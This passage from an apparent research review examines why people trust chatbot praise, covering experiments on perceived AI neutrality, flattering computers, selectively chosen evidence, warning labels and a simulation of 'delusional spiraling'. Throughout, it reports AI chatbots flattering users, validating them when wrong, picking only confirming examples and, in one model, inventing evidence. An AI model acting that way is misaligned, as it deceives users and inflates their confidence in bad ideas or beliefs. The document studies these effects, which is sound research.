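The neutrality ratings call for caution because participants gave them after the debate, when they might have resented an AI for arguing with them. Ballot and colleagues also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left the most trusting people in the group that believed it was debating a human. They suggest that chatbots may have lost some of their reputation for neutrality since Boissin and colleagues' study, or that people are warier of AI when the subject is their health.

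Reviews of many experiments also give little support to the idea that machines are generally more persuasive. A 2023 meta-analysis by Guanxiong Huang and Sai Wang combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, it found that AI and human sources had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but that AI had less effect on intentions. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) surveys more recent work. In one study it covers, by Böhm and colleagues, people thought an adviser less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. In another, by Teigen and colleagues, people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from AI.

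Maier and colleagues cite two studies that are closer to sycophancy because they involve advice on how selfishly to behave. In one, advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a person or an AI. In the other, people playing economic games preferred human advice and behaved more generously after it.

Most of these messages gave reasons that readers could weigh. *Just the Facts* (2026) links AI's success in reducing conspiracy beliefs to its factual arguments more than to rapport or storytelling. Who wrote a message should matter less when it contains good evidence. A compliment such as "this is an exceptional idea" contains almost no evidence apart from the writer's opinion, so readers have to rely on what they think of the writer. An authorship label might therefore have more effect on a bare compliment than on a policy argument. The replies in Cheng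 and colleagues' study were between the two, because they judged the participant's behaviour and argued for that judgement.

### Good news from a machine

In *Thumbs Up or Down* (2022), the marketing researchers Yalcin, Lim and colleagues ran ten studies of how people react to decisions about themselves, such as whether to accept their application. People reacted less positively to a favourable decision if an algorithm had made it than if a person had. The difference was smaller for rejections. Managers had predicted that the source would not matter in this way.

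The researchers attribute the result to how people explain success and failure. *Thumbs Up of Down*, an earlier version of the paper, says that people find it easier to credit themselves for a favourable decision when a human made it than when an algorithm did. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms* that after a rejection people look for something else to blame, whoever made the decision.

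Taking credit for an acceptance is close to believing one's work is good. An acceptance raises people's opinion of themselves if they think it was because of who they are, but not if they think they happened to meet an algorithm's criteria. If people respond to praise in the same way, a chatbot's compliment should raise their opinion of their ideas less than a person's would, which is the opposite of the first prediction.

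However, praise from a chatbot may feel more personal to a user than an acceptance by an algorithm. An algorithm that processes applications may seem to compare everyone against the same few criteria, and people tend to expect machines to miss what is distinctive about each case. A chatbot that praises a research idea usually restates the idea and describes specific parts of it as original.

In 2023, Aaron Garvey, TaeWoo Kim and Adam Duhachek published a similar result for offers to customers. When an offer was worse than expected, people responded better if it came from an AI than from a person, and the reverse was true when it was better than expected. The researchers attribute this to people seeing less greed in an AI that makes a poor offer, and less kindness in one that makes a generous offer, than they would in a person.

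So a machine's lack of motives can also be a disadvantage, because people enjoy kindness. This need not contradict the explanation from perceived neutrality, since a compliment can please someone without changing her view of her work, and the offers to customers mainly tested how pleased people were. A researcher might be happier to hear "this is excellent" from her supervisor than from a chatbot, but still take the chatbot's opinion as better evidence if she thinks the supervisor was trying to encourage her.

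The offers also suggest that seeming to have no motives should help machines most when they deliver something unwelcome. Some of the earlier research supports this, since people were more receptive to opposing political views from AI. But in the COVID-19 debates, participants resisted an unwelcome argument more when they thought it came from an AI. Praise is rarely unwelcome, so even if people do take bad news better from a machine, that would not explain why they believe its praise.

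## Other explanations of why the praise works

Telling people that a machine wrote an approving reply does not seem to make the reply more influential, so perceived neutrality is probably not the whole reason praise from a chatbot works. Other possible explanations do not require people to believe that machines are neutral. People may respond to the chatbot much as they would to a person, like it because they feel understood, find its reasons convincing, or rely on evidence that it has selected to suit them.

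### Treating the computer like a person

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that people apply the same social rules to computers as to each other, an idea they called "computers are social actors". *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection* (Miura and Nittono) describes an early test in which a computer taught people trivia, quizzed them on it and then praised its own performance. People seemed to spare the computer's feelings, rating it as friendlier and more competent when they answered on that same machine than when they used another computer or a paper form.

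If people are polite to computers, they may also enjoy compliments from them. Fogg and Nass (1997) tested this in *Silicon sycophants* with 41 people who played a guessing game. Each player thought of an animal, and the computer tried to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. When it guessed wrong, the player typed in a new question to improve its later guesses. One group received praise for their questions and believed it was sincere. A second group received praise but knew it had nothing to do with the quality of their questions, and a third received generic feedback.

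Players who knew the praise was empty still felt better than those who got generic feedback. They also rated their own performance higher and thought better of both the computer and the interaction. Their responses were similar to those of players who believed the praise was sincere.

Perceived neutrality does not easily explain this result. The formula for updating on praise implies that compliments given regardless of quality should not change anyone's opinion of their work. The players knew the computer wasn't judging their questions, so they could not have seen it as an objective judge of them.

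With only about 14 people in each group, though, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more between the two kinds of praise, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage for sincere praise. Fogg and Nass also had no group that received praise from a person, so they relied on a comparison with earlier research to conclude that flattery from computers and people has similar effects. Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf made the same kind of comparison in *The Impact of Verbal versus Text-Only Computer Feedback on Social Presence*. They studied 134 people who received praise or criticism from a computer, and also found reactions like those that people have to each other.

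Miura and Nittono later repeated the guessing game with Japanese students and analyzed data from 50 of them. They told the students that the computer's comments were random. Praise made the students calmer, but those who were praised did not like the computer significantly more than students who received no comments did. The praised students also rated their own performance only slightly higher (4.51 out of 10, compared with 4.19), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

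In another of their experiments, 72 students took a quiz in which the computer sometimes suggested that an answer was wrong. Students who received praise changed their answer after an average of 1.2 of the seven suggestions, compared with 2.1 for students who received no comments, but this difference was not significant either. Some praised students found the praise hard to believe or even annoying, and the researchers suspect they took it for sarcasm.

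Eun-Ju Lee's experiments help explain how people can enjoy a computer's flattery without trusting what it tells them. In the second experiment in *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?* (Lee, 2010), people found a flattering computer more socially attractive than one that made generic comments, but they were also more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answer. The title of her 2009 paper, *I like you, but I won't listen to you*, describes the same combination.

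The suspicion disappeared when people had to do a second task at the same time. This resembles Campbell and Kirmani's finding that busy customers were less likely to think about a salesperson's motives. Someone who reads a chatbot's compliment carefully may therefore be more sceptical than someone who reads it while writing a paper. The suspicion also suggests that people do not automatically assume a computer has no wish to please, since flattery would then give them no reason to doubt its claims.

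Even if people respond to chatbots exactly as they respond to each other, this explains only why a chatbot's praise works at all, not why it would work better than a friend's. People should discount both equally. The social explanation therefore predicts that the same compliment will have about the same influence whether people think it comes from a person or a machine. Cheng and colleagues found something close to this for approval in a quarrel.

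This explanation also suggests that a more humanlike chatbot should have more influence, but the evidence for this is poor. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they thought the AI was, the less often they changed their answers. In the second, which involved moral choices such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you, people liked a humanlike voice agent better but followed a robotic one more. In the last, a self-driving car simulation, people did not consistently follow either type of agent.

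According to Georgia Tech, Scott-Sharoni's findings suggest that people tend to see machines as more objective, which would support the perceived neutrality explanation. But the AI in the trivia experiment answered factual questions, where people might expect a robotic agent to be more accurate as well as more neutral. Cheng and colleagues studied approval instead of answers and found no significant difference between friendly and machine-like replies.

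A friendly manner can also make people suspicious. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment in which people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Each chatbot either kept its position or moved towards the user's, and either complimented the user or stayed neutral in tone. People found a chatbot less genuine when it both changed its position and complimented them, but many found it more authentic when it changed its position without compliments. People may recognise a flattering chatbot by its compliments, as they do with other people, and not notice when it flatters them only by agreeing.

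### Feeling understood

A chatbot that praises an idea usually describes it first, often more clearly than the user did. The user may like the reply mainly because she finally feels understood. If so, she does not need to think the chatbot is impartial, just as she does not need to think a close friend is.

The best evidence comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o. Because GPT-4o tended to affirm users even without instructions to do so, the researchers used a second pass to remove affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

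At the end of each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They generally preferred friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among those with the sycophantic chatbot than among those with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the three weeks.

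The researchers then estimated how much of the difference came from participants' experience of the conversations. Feeling understood accounted for 59% of it, finding the conversations helpful for 48% and feeling good for 34%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the three experiences overlap. For example, someone who feels understood will probably also find the conversation helpful. Increased certainty did not account for the difference, and users of the sycophantic chatbot did not become significantly more certain of their views than users of the neutral one.

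These percentages come from mediation analysis, so they have the same weakness as perceived objectivity ratings taken after a compliment. Someone who already preferred the chatbot for another reason might afterwards say it understood her.

A separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues bears more directly on perceived objectivity. They had 500 people talk briefly with all three kinds of chatbot, unlabelled and in random order, and then choose one to keep talking to. The 54.6% who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than others to say that theirs understood them best, while people who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that theirs gave the most objective advice. So people who particularly valued objectivity tended to prefer the chatbot that questioned them.

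This makes it less likely that perceived objectivity is the main attraction. It does not mean that users of the sycophantic chatbot saw it as biased, because they were giving reasons for preferring one chatbot to the others, and a person can think two advisers are both fair and choose the one who is easier to talk to.

What attracts people to a chatbot may also differ from what makes its praise convincing. Ibrahim and colleagues mostly measured where people would go for advice and how they felt about it, not whether people believed their own plans were good. Users of the sycophantic chatbot did report stronger intentions to act on its advice, but three weeks of affirmation did not significantly raise how they rated themselves relative to the average person.

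Feeling understood could still make praise more convincing if users take understanding as a sign of good judgment. Someone who understands an idea is more likely to notice whether it is good, so their praise is better evidence than praise from someone who skimmed it. If an accurate summary convinces a researcher that the chatbot is the good judge from the earlier example rather than the poor one, its praise should raise her belief in her idea to 0.50 instead of 0.23. But she would be wrong to draw that conclusion from the summary if the chatbot is much better at summarising ideas than judging them.

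An experiment could separate the effect of feeling understood from that of perceived objectivity by giving everyone the same compliment on their idea, but showing half of them an accurate summary of the idea first. If feeling understood matters, the compliment should have more influence on people who saw the summary than on people who didn't, even when both rate the chatbot as equally objective.

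### The reasons do the persuading

A chatbot usually gives reasons for its praise. It might call an idea excellent because it connects two fields, avoids a known problem with earlier methods and would be cheap to test. If the user is persuaded by these reasons rather than by the chatbot's perceived objectivity, the same reply from a stranger or in an anonymous note should persuade her about as much. A bare "this is excellent" should have little effect on her, however objective she thinks the chatbot is.

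Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of giving reasons for answers to factual questions. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI called Theta supplied answers that were right half the time, sometimes with a paragraph of supporting detail and sometimes without.

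| Theta's answer | Participants who agreed | Participants' confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no reasons | 67.2% | 4.55 |
| Correct, with reasons | 78.2% | 5.26 |
| Incorrect, no reasons | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Incorrect, with reasons | 82.8% | 5.47 |

When Theta gave reasons for its answer, people were more likely to agree with it and more confident in their own answer, whether Theta was right or wrong. They rated the reasons for wrong answers about as good a justification (5.51 out of 7) as the reasons for right ones (5.52). Only 28% wanted to ask a follow-up question when Theta's answer came with reasons, compared with about two thirds or more when it came without them. A chatbot user who gets a well-argued compliment may similarly feel no need to ask anything further.

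Theta's answers also had considerable influence when they came without reasons. When Kim and colleagues tested the questions on other people, who had no help, fewer than half answered each one correctly. With a correct answer from Theta and no reasons, 67.2% did. The answer alone therefore seems to have raised accuracy by at least 17 percentage points, and the reasons added another 11. Reasons alone can't explain this, because people were to some extent willing to take Theta's word. But they may have done so because they thought an AI was likely to know the facts, which doesn't require them to see it as neutral.

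Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, that an AI's wrong verdict was more persuasive when it came with a reason. Their 1,192 participants rated how true news headlines or trivia statements were, saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their ratings. One group saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while another also saw a reason. For instance, the AI supported a false headline about an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a bus tour that Planned Parenthood had announced.

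People moved further towards a wrong verdict when it came with a reason. They found the reason less credible when it did not logically support the verdict, which suggests that they paid some attention to the argument. Trust in AI did not necessarily affect how well people resisted the false explanations. This fits the idea that much of the persuasion came from the arguments, although trust in AI is broader than perceived objectivity.

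Other experiments found less benefit from reasons. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a question alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer but did not improve with the explanation, even though they had become more confident. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining an AI's verdict had no significant effect on people's confidence in their decisions, which averaged 5.70 out of 7 with an explanation and 5.78 without one.

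The length of a chatbot's response may also make its praise more persuasive. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A long list of strengths might therefore make a compliment more convincing even if the user does not examine each one.

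The test closest to sycophantic praise is the third experiment in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje and colleagues. Whether a chatbot was agreeable or disagreeable affected how extreme people's views became only if the chatbot supplied facts. The researchers conclude in the abstract that one-sided facts also drove the effect on certainty. This is good evidence that reasons matter more than warmth when a chatbot hardens someone's political views.

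But it may not apply to compliments on someone's work. Most people in a debate about gun control have heard the other side's arguments, and they are unlikely to learn much from a chatbot's approval. A researcher with an untested idea has much less evidence to judge it by, so even unsupported praise could affect her estimate of it. None of these experiments kept the praise of a person's own idea the same while varying the reasons for it.

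Researchers could also warn some participants in such an experiment that developers trained the chatbot on ratings that favour pleasing replies. If the reasons persuade by themselves, the warning should weaken a bare compliment more than one with reasons that people can check. If persuasion depends mainly on perceived objectivity, the warning should greatly weaken both.

### Seeing only the evidence that fits

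A user can also reach the wrong conclusion from reasons that are all true. Suppose she asks a chatbot about her theory and it mentions three real studies that support the theory but leaves out ten that don't. She might check all three and become much more confident, even if she ignores the chatbot's opinion.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models this as a sampling problem. The paper opens with Gemini 3 Pro calling the paper's subject a "strong, timely, and high-impact research topic", but the paper's own model does not need any praise. In it, the user tells the chatbot a belief, and a sycophantic chatbot chooses examples that would be typical if that belief were true, whereas an unbiased one would ignore the belief and choose examples from the world as it is.

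A puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960, in which people try to discover the rule behind a set of three numbers, illustrates the model. Suppose the numbers are 2, 4 and 6, and a user thinks the rule is equally likely to be "any three even numbers" or "three even numbers, each two more than the last". If the numbers must be between 1 and 20 and can repeat, 1,000 ordered sets satisfy the first rule but only eight satisfy the second.

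The user says she suspects the second rule, and the chatbot replies with 8, 10, 12. If she thinks this is a random example of the true rule, her belief in the second rule should rise from 50% to over 99%, because the chance of getting this set is 1 in 8 under the second rule and 1 in 1,000 under the first. But if the chatbot picked the set to match her guess, she would have been just as likely to see it under either rule, so her belief should stay at 50%.

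A random example of the first rule would have fit her guess only eight times in 1,000, so if that rule is correct, an unbiased chatbot would almost certainly have shown her immediately that she was wrong.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that sycophantic examples do not, on average, change what a group of such users believes. In their model, the chance that a user states a hypothesis equals the user's confidence in it. Suppose 100 users start out 70% sure of rule A and 30% sure of rule B. About 70 of them will tell the chatbot that they suspect A, and 30 will say B. After many confirming examples, the first 70 will be almost certain of A and the other 30 almost certain of B, but the group's average belief in A will still be 70%, no closer to the truth.

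The users in this model reason correctly from the examples and are wrong only about how the chatbot chose them. None of them believes something because it is pleasant. The problem may be worse with real people, who already tend to look for examples that fit their hypothesis. Batista and Griffiths cite research on people who search for "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" without noticing that their wording affects what they find.

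They tested the model on 557 people, who tried to work out the rule with help from GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Everyone began with 2, 4, 6, and in each of three rounds they guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its next example. In one group it had no special instructions, and in another it was told to validate people enthusiastically but not which numbers to choose.

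| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot became more confident on average, although 94% of them had not found the rule. Their results were statistically similar to those of people whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses. People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often, and their confidence fell sharply, which was appropriate because most of them still had not found it.

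In the random group, 16.1% of participants dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group that saw confirming examples. Those who dropped out of the random group may have been the most confused, but even if none of them had found the rule, roughly a quarter of the group would still have found it.

The evidence that confirming examples prevent discovery is weaker than the evidence that they raise confidence. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting examples was not statistically significant. Enthusiastic validation did not seem to reduce discovery further, since 11.8% of people who received it found the rule, a higher rate than with the ordinary chatbot. This fits the idea that the choice of examples matters more than the compliments.

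An ordinary chatbot may be more sycophantic on some subjects than on others. According to Iyer, the default version of GPT-4o did not make people's views on gun control significantly more extreme in Rathje and colleagues' experiment. In the number game, by contrast, a user states a guess and asks for help with it. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a chatbot may treat this as a request to confirm the guess. Someone who describes her idea and asks what a chatbot thinks of it is making a similar request.

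This explanation predicts that a chatbot could make users overconfident without complimenting them, by choosing evidence that suited them. It also predicts that complete evidence would correct a bad idea even for users convinced that machines are neutral. If perceived objectivity were all that mattered, the chatbot's verdict would sway these users, so its praise should still persuade them even when it showed them all the evidence.

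### Which explanations can be true together

The most direct alternative to perceived neutrality is that users treat the chatbot as a person. Someone who responds to a compliment as if it came from a friend is not, at that moment, giving it extra weight because it came from a machine. Both explanations could still be true, for different people or for one person at different times. A user might enjoy the compliment during a conversation and later think that the chatbot had no reason to flatter her.

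Feeling understood can work alongside perceived objectivity and may even increase it. If a user thinks her idea is good, a chatbot that understands it and agrees with her may seem both perceptive and fair. But an AI label made people feel less heard in the experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, even though such a label could also make a reply seem more neutral. These opposing effects are another possible reason why Cheng and colleagues found no effect of the label on influence.

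The reasons a chatbot gives for its praise can explain why the praise persuades, without perceived objectivity, when the user can check them. If a chatbot praises a proof because it avoids a particular assumption, a mathematician can check this in the proof, so it hardly matters who pointed it out. If it praises an idea because nobody has tried it before, she would have to search the literature or take the chatbot's word for it. Perceived objectivity could then make the reason more persuasive.

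The effect of selected evidence depends even more on what the user believes about the source. Batista and Griffiths's model applies only if she treats the examples as a fair sample, which she is more likely to do if she thinks the chatbot is neutral. She might also do so without any opinion about machines, because she never wonders what the chatbot left out. Their experiment did not vary what participants believed about the chatbot, so it can't distinguish between these two reasons.

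Because the causes can depend on each other, researchers can't divide the influence of praise neatly between them. Suppose a user thinks an idea has a 30% chance of success, and raises her estimate to 60% after a chatbot praises the idea and cites three supporting studies. With a warning that the chatbot picks evidence to please her, she raises it only to 35%. With neither the warning nor the studies, she raises it to 40%. The warning removes 25 of the 30 points, and leaving out the studies removes 20. An experimenter who tested only the warning might attribute five sixths of the effect to perceived objectivity, while one who tested only the studies might attribute two thirds of it to the evidence.

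## Whether knowing about sycophancy reduces trust or influence

If a chatbot's praise is persuasive because the chatbot seems objective, the praise should be less persuasive when the chatbot seems less objective. Researchers can test this by warning people that chatbots flatter. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning about political bias made ChatGPT's arguments against people's beliefs less persuasive, but people may be less willing to discount a compliment because of a warning.

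In principle, a warning could have a large effect. In the earlier example, learning the chatbot's true false-praise rate should lower the user's belief in her idea from 0.54 to 0.23.

### A warning above the chat

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings on people who had been in a real dispute, for example over excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. Each of the 2,610 participants in the analysis discussed their dispute with a sycophantic chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

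The groups differed only in the banner shown above the chat throughout. One group had no banner. The second group's banner read, "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third group read that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth read the same warning, plus a sentence saying that this behaviour had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said how right they thought they had been in the dispute. They also rated how willing they were to make amends, using statements such as "I should apologize for what happened."

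The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on any of these ratings, but both explicit warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. Moral trust fell by 0.18 standard deviations with the shorter warning and 0.16 with the longer one. Either warning lowered performance trust and perceived objectivity by 0.11 each. People who saw a warning also said they were less likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions (by 0.15 and 0.11), and the longer warning lowered their rating of its replies by 0.14.

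These changes are small. If one compared a random person who saw a warning with a random person who saw no banner, the person who saw the warning would rate the chatbot as less objective about 53% of the time, excluding ties. If warnings had no effect, this would be 50%.

The effects on how people saw the dispute were smaller still, and none was statistically significant. The table gives them in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

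| Banner | Self-rated rightness | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| AI, not human | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy warning | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Sycophancy warning with harms | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot but not how much it influences them, and that labels may therefore give a false sense of protection.

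### How large an effect the experiment could miss

Because a real effect can fail to reach statistical significance, the researchers set a stricter rule before collecting data. They would count a banner as having no meaningful effect on influence only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more.

A fall in self-rated rightness counts as an improvement, because the chatbot had been telling people they were right. The intervals for the two explicit warnings extend to falls of 0.19 and 0.20, so neither warning meets the rule. For willingness to repair, only the longer warning meets it. The paper's abstract, which says that the warnings did not "reliably" reduce sycophancy's influence, fits this evidence better than its title does.

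The results are also poor evidence that the warnings changed perceived objectivity more than influence. Perceived objectivity fell by 0.11, which was significant, and self-rated rightness fell by 0.08 or 0.09, which was not, but these estimates are nearly the same size. The difference between perception and influence is clearer for moral trust, which fell by about twice as much as self-rated rightness.

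The experiment can't refute the explanation from perceived neutrality, because the warnings barely changed perceived objectivity. A correlation of 0.5 between perceived objectivity and self-rated rightness would be strong for ratings like these. Even if that whole correlation existed because perceived objectivity makes people believe the chatbot, a fall of 0.11 in objectivity would lower self-rated rightness by only about 0.05 (0.11 × 0.5). The measured falls in self-rated rightness were slightly larger.

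Detecting an effect of 0.05 reliably would take more than 5,000 people in each group, and this experiment had about 650. Researchers could instead look for a more effective warning, but on the same assumptions, it would have to lower perceived objectivity by 0.3 standard deviations to change self-rated rightness by 0.15, the smallest effect the experiment was designed to detect.

The timing of the objectivity rating makes the result even harder to interpret. Participants gave it after eight turns with a chatbot that took their side, and agreement can make a chatbot seem fair. The warning may have lowered perceived objectivity more at first, and the chatbot's agreement may then have partly reversed the drop.

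The experiment is more informative about whether such banners protect people. In the earlier live-chat study, a sycophantic chatbot raised people's ratings of how right they were by 1.06 points on a seven-point scale. Assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 points in the new experiment, the longer warning lowered these ratings by about 0.14 points, and the interval allows a fall of at most 0.3. So the warning probably removed less than a third of the effect and may have removed none. This comparison has to assume that sycophancy was equally influential in both experiments, because the new one did not include a frank chatbot.

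### Why people might not use the warning

A user who reads that a chatbot "may" agree with her when she is wrong does not learn how often it does so. The banners did not include the false-praise rate that the formula requires. A banner stating that the chatbot had taken the user's side in 90 of 100 test cases where independent judges had not would give her an estimate of that rate.

A participant might also believe the warning but think it applies to other people. Ibrahim and colleagues mention this possibility, which resembles the bias blind spot. She could accept that the chatbot flatters people who are in the wrong but be sure that she was in the right, so the warning would give her no reason to change her mind.

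Both warning banners described a tactic without explaining why the chatbot would flatter anyone. This may matter because Campbell and Kirmani found that reminders of motives made busy customers suspicious, but reminders of tactics did not. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study with 1,500 participants, reports that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade reduces persuasion. A sycophancy warning could similarly explain why training makes chatbots flatter users.

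Another possibility is that sycophancy persuades people by making them feel understood, validated and cared for. The banners had no significant effect on these feelings, so a warning about objectivity may not reduce this influence. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, because it did not vary how understood people felt.

Older research on flattery supports the idea that people can see through a compliment and still respond to it. Players in Fogg and Nass's guessing game knew the computer's praise was empty and enjoyed it anyway. According to Scientific American, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied whether flattery works even on people who recognise it in their 2010 paper, *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*.

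In one of their studies, which HKUST describes, 55 students read a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store. The researchers measured the students' instant reactions to the store and their considered opinions of it. Three days later, they asked the students again what they thought of the store and whether they intended to shop there.

Chan and Sengupta distinguish people's immediate, implicit attitude from the explicit attitude they form after correcting for the flatterer's motives. According to the abstract in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, the implicit attitude was more influential. Flattery could therefore affect people even after they had consciously corrected for it.

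The warned chatbot users may have done something similar, rating the chatbot lower when asked about it while keeping the favourable view of themselves that it had encouraged. But the leaflet study measured how much people liked a shop, so it does not show that recognised flattery changes people's opinion of themselves or their ideas.

### Warnings about persuasion and wrong answers

Warnings seem to work better when an AI is trying to change someone's mind. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) pooled several experiments and found that warnings reduced the persuasive effect by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). A general warning worked almost as well as the full set, reducing the effect by 46%. These results depend on pooling the data. In the second study alone, with 1,216 participants, the effect of the general warning fell just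 short of significance (p = 0.053) and that of a more specific warning just reached it (p = 0.046).

A 2026 paper by Marvel and Ju, *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, is about political conversations with chatbots that agree with the user. Inoculation means warning people about a form of influence beforehand so they can resist it. According to a summary of the paper by Ibrahim and colleagues, warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophancy caused.

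So even within politics, warnings may help people resist an AI that pushes them but not one that encourages them. This would make sense if warnings mainly make people feel free to argue, as they seemed to in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment.

Warnings about AI mistakes can also make people distrust good advice along with bad. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave eight maths puzzles to 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. Each puzzle came with an answer from ChatGPT, and half the answers were wrong. Students could accept the answer or solve the puzzle themselves.

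Beforehand, 19 of the students read a text about how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it wisely. They spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it. The other 17 read only a short general introduction.

| Students | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Read the full text | 48.7% | 63.2% |
| Read the introduction only | 55.9% | 80.9% |

The full text did not significantly reduce how often students accepted wrong answers, but it made them reject more right ones. They became more doubtful without becoming better at telling good advice from bad. Students who took longer to decide also accepted fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones.

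The study had too few students to show clearly whether reading the full text changed how often they accepted wrong answers. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. Students who read the full text also did not report learning significantly more about ChatGPT's limitations than the others did, perhaps because they already knew those limitations.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite this study as evidence that a false sense of understanding makes people rely more on AI. The students who read the full text felt they understood ChatGPT better, but they accepted fewer of its answers, whether right or wrong. The study is therefore better evidence of excessive doubt than of excessive reliance.

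Larger experiments on such teaching have had mixed results. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes research by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice got worse during the experiment. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy intervention improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task.

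Unlike a maths student checking ChatGPT's answer, someone praised for a new idea usually can't verify the praise, so a warning about sycophancy can only make her believe all of it less. According to the formula, that is the right response to a flatterer, but it won't help her work out which of her ideas deserved the praise.

### A perfectly rational user who has been warned

People might fail to heed a warning because they are inattentive or want to believe the chatbot. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether a user with neither weakness would be safe. They simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who always updates her beliefs correctly, given what she believes about the chatbot.

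One of their examples is a user who is unsure whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are safe, and she starts out 50% sure of it. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. The more confident she is that vaccines are safe, the more likely she is to say so.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
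3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully, while a sycophantic reply supports whatever the user just said, inventing the evidence if necessary.
4. The user updates her belief.

The sycophancy rate is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. For each rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, the researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, an outcome they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

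A naive user thinks every reply is impartial, so each piece of evidence changes her odds by a factor of 1.5. She needs only 12 more reports of danger than of safety to go from 50% to over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. She almost never became that sure with an impartial chatbot, but she did in half of the conversations with a completely sycophantic one, because it confirmed whichever opinion she happened to express early on.

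An informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often it is. She first treats every sycophancy rate as equally likely, then learns about the chatbot and about vaccines at the same time.

Suppose a user knows that half of a chatbot's replies are sycophantic and that the rest are correct 60% of the time. She thinks there is a 50% chance that vaccines are dangerous, and she tells the chatbot she suspects they are. Because sycophantic replies always agree, the chatbot will agree 80% of the time if she is right and 70% of the time if she is wrong. Its agreement should therefore raise her belief to just 53%, compared with 60% for a naive user who assumes that no replies are sycophantic. If it disagrees, her belief should fall to 40%, as a naive user's would, because a sycophantic reply never disagrees.

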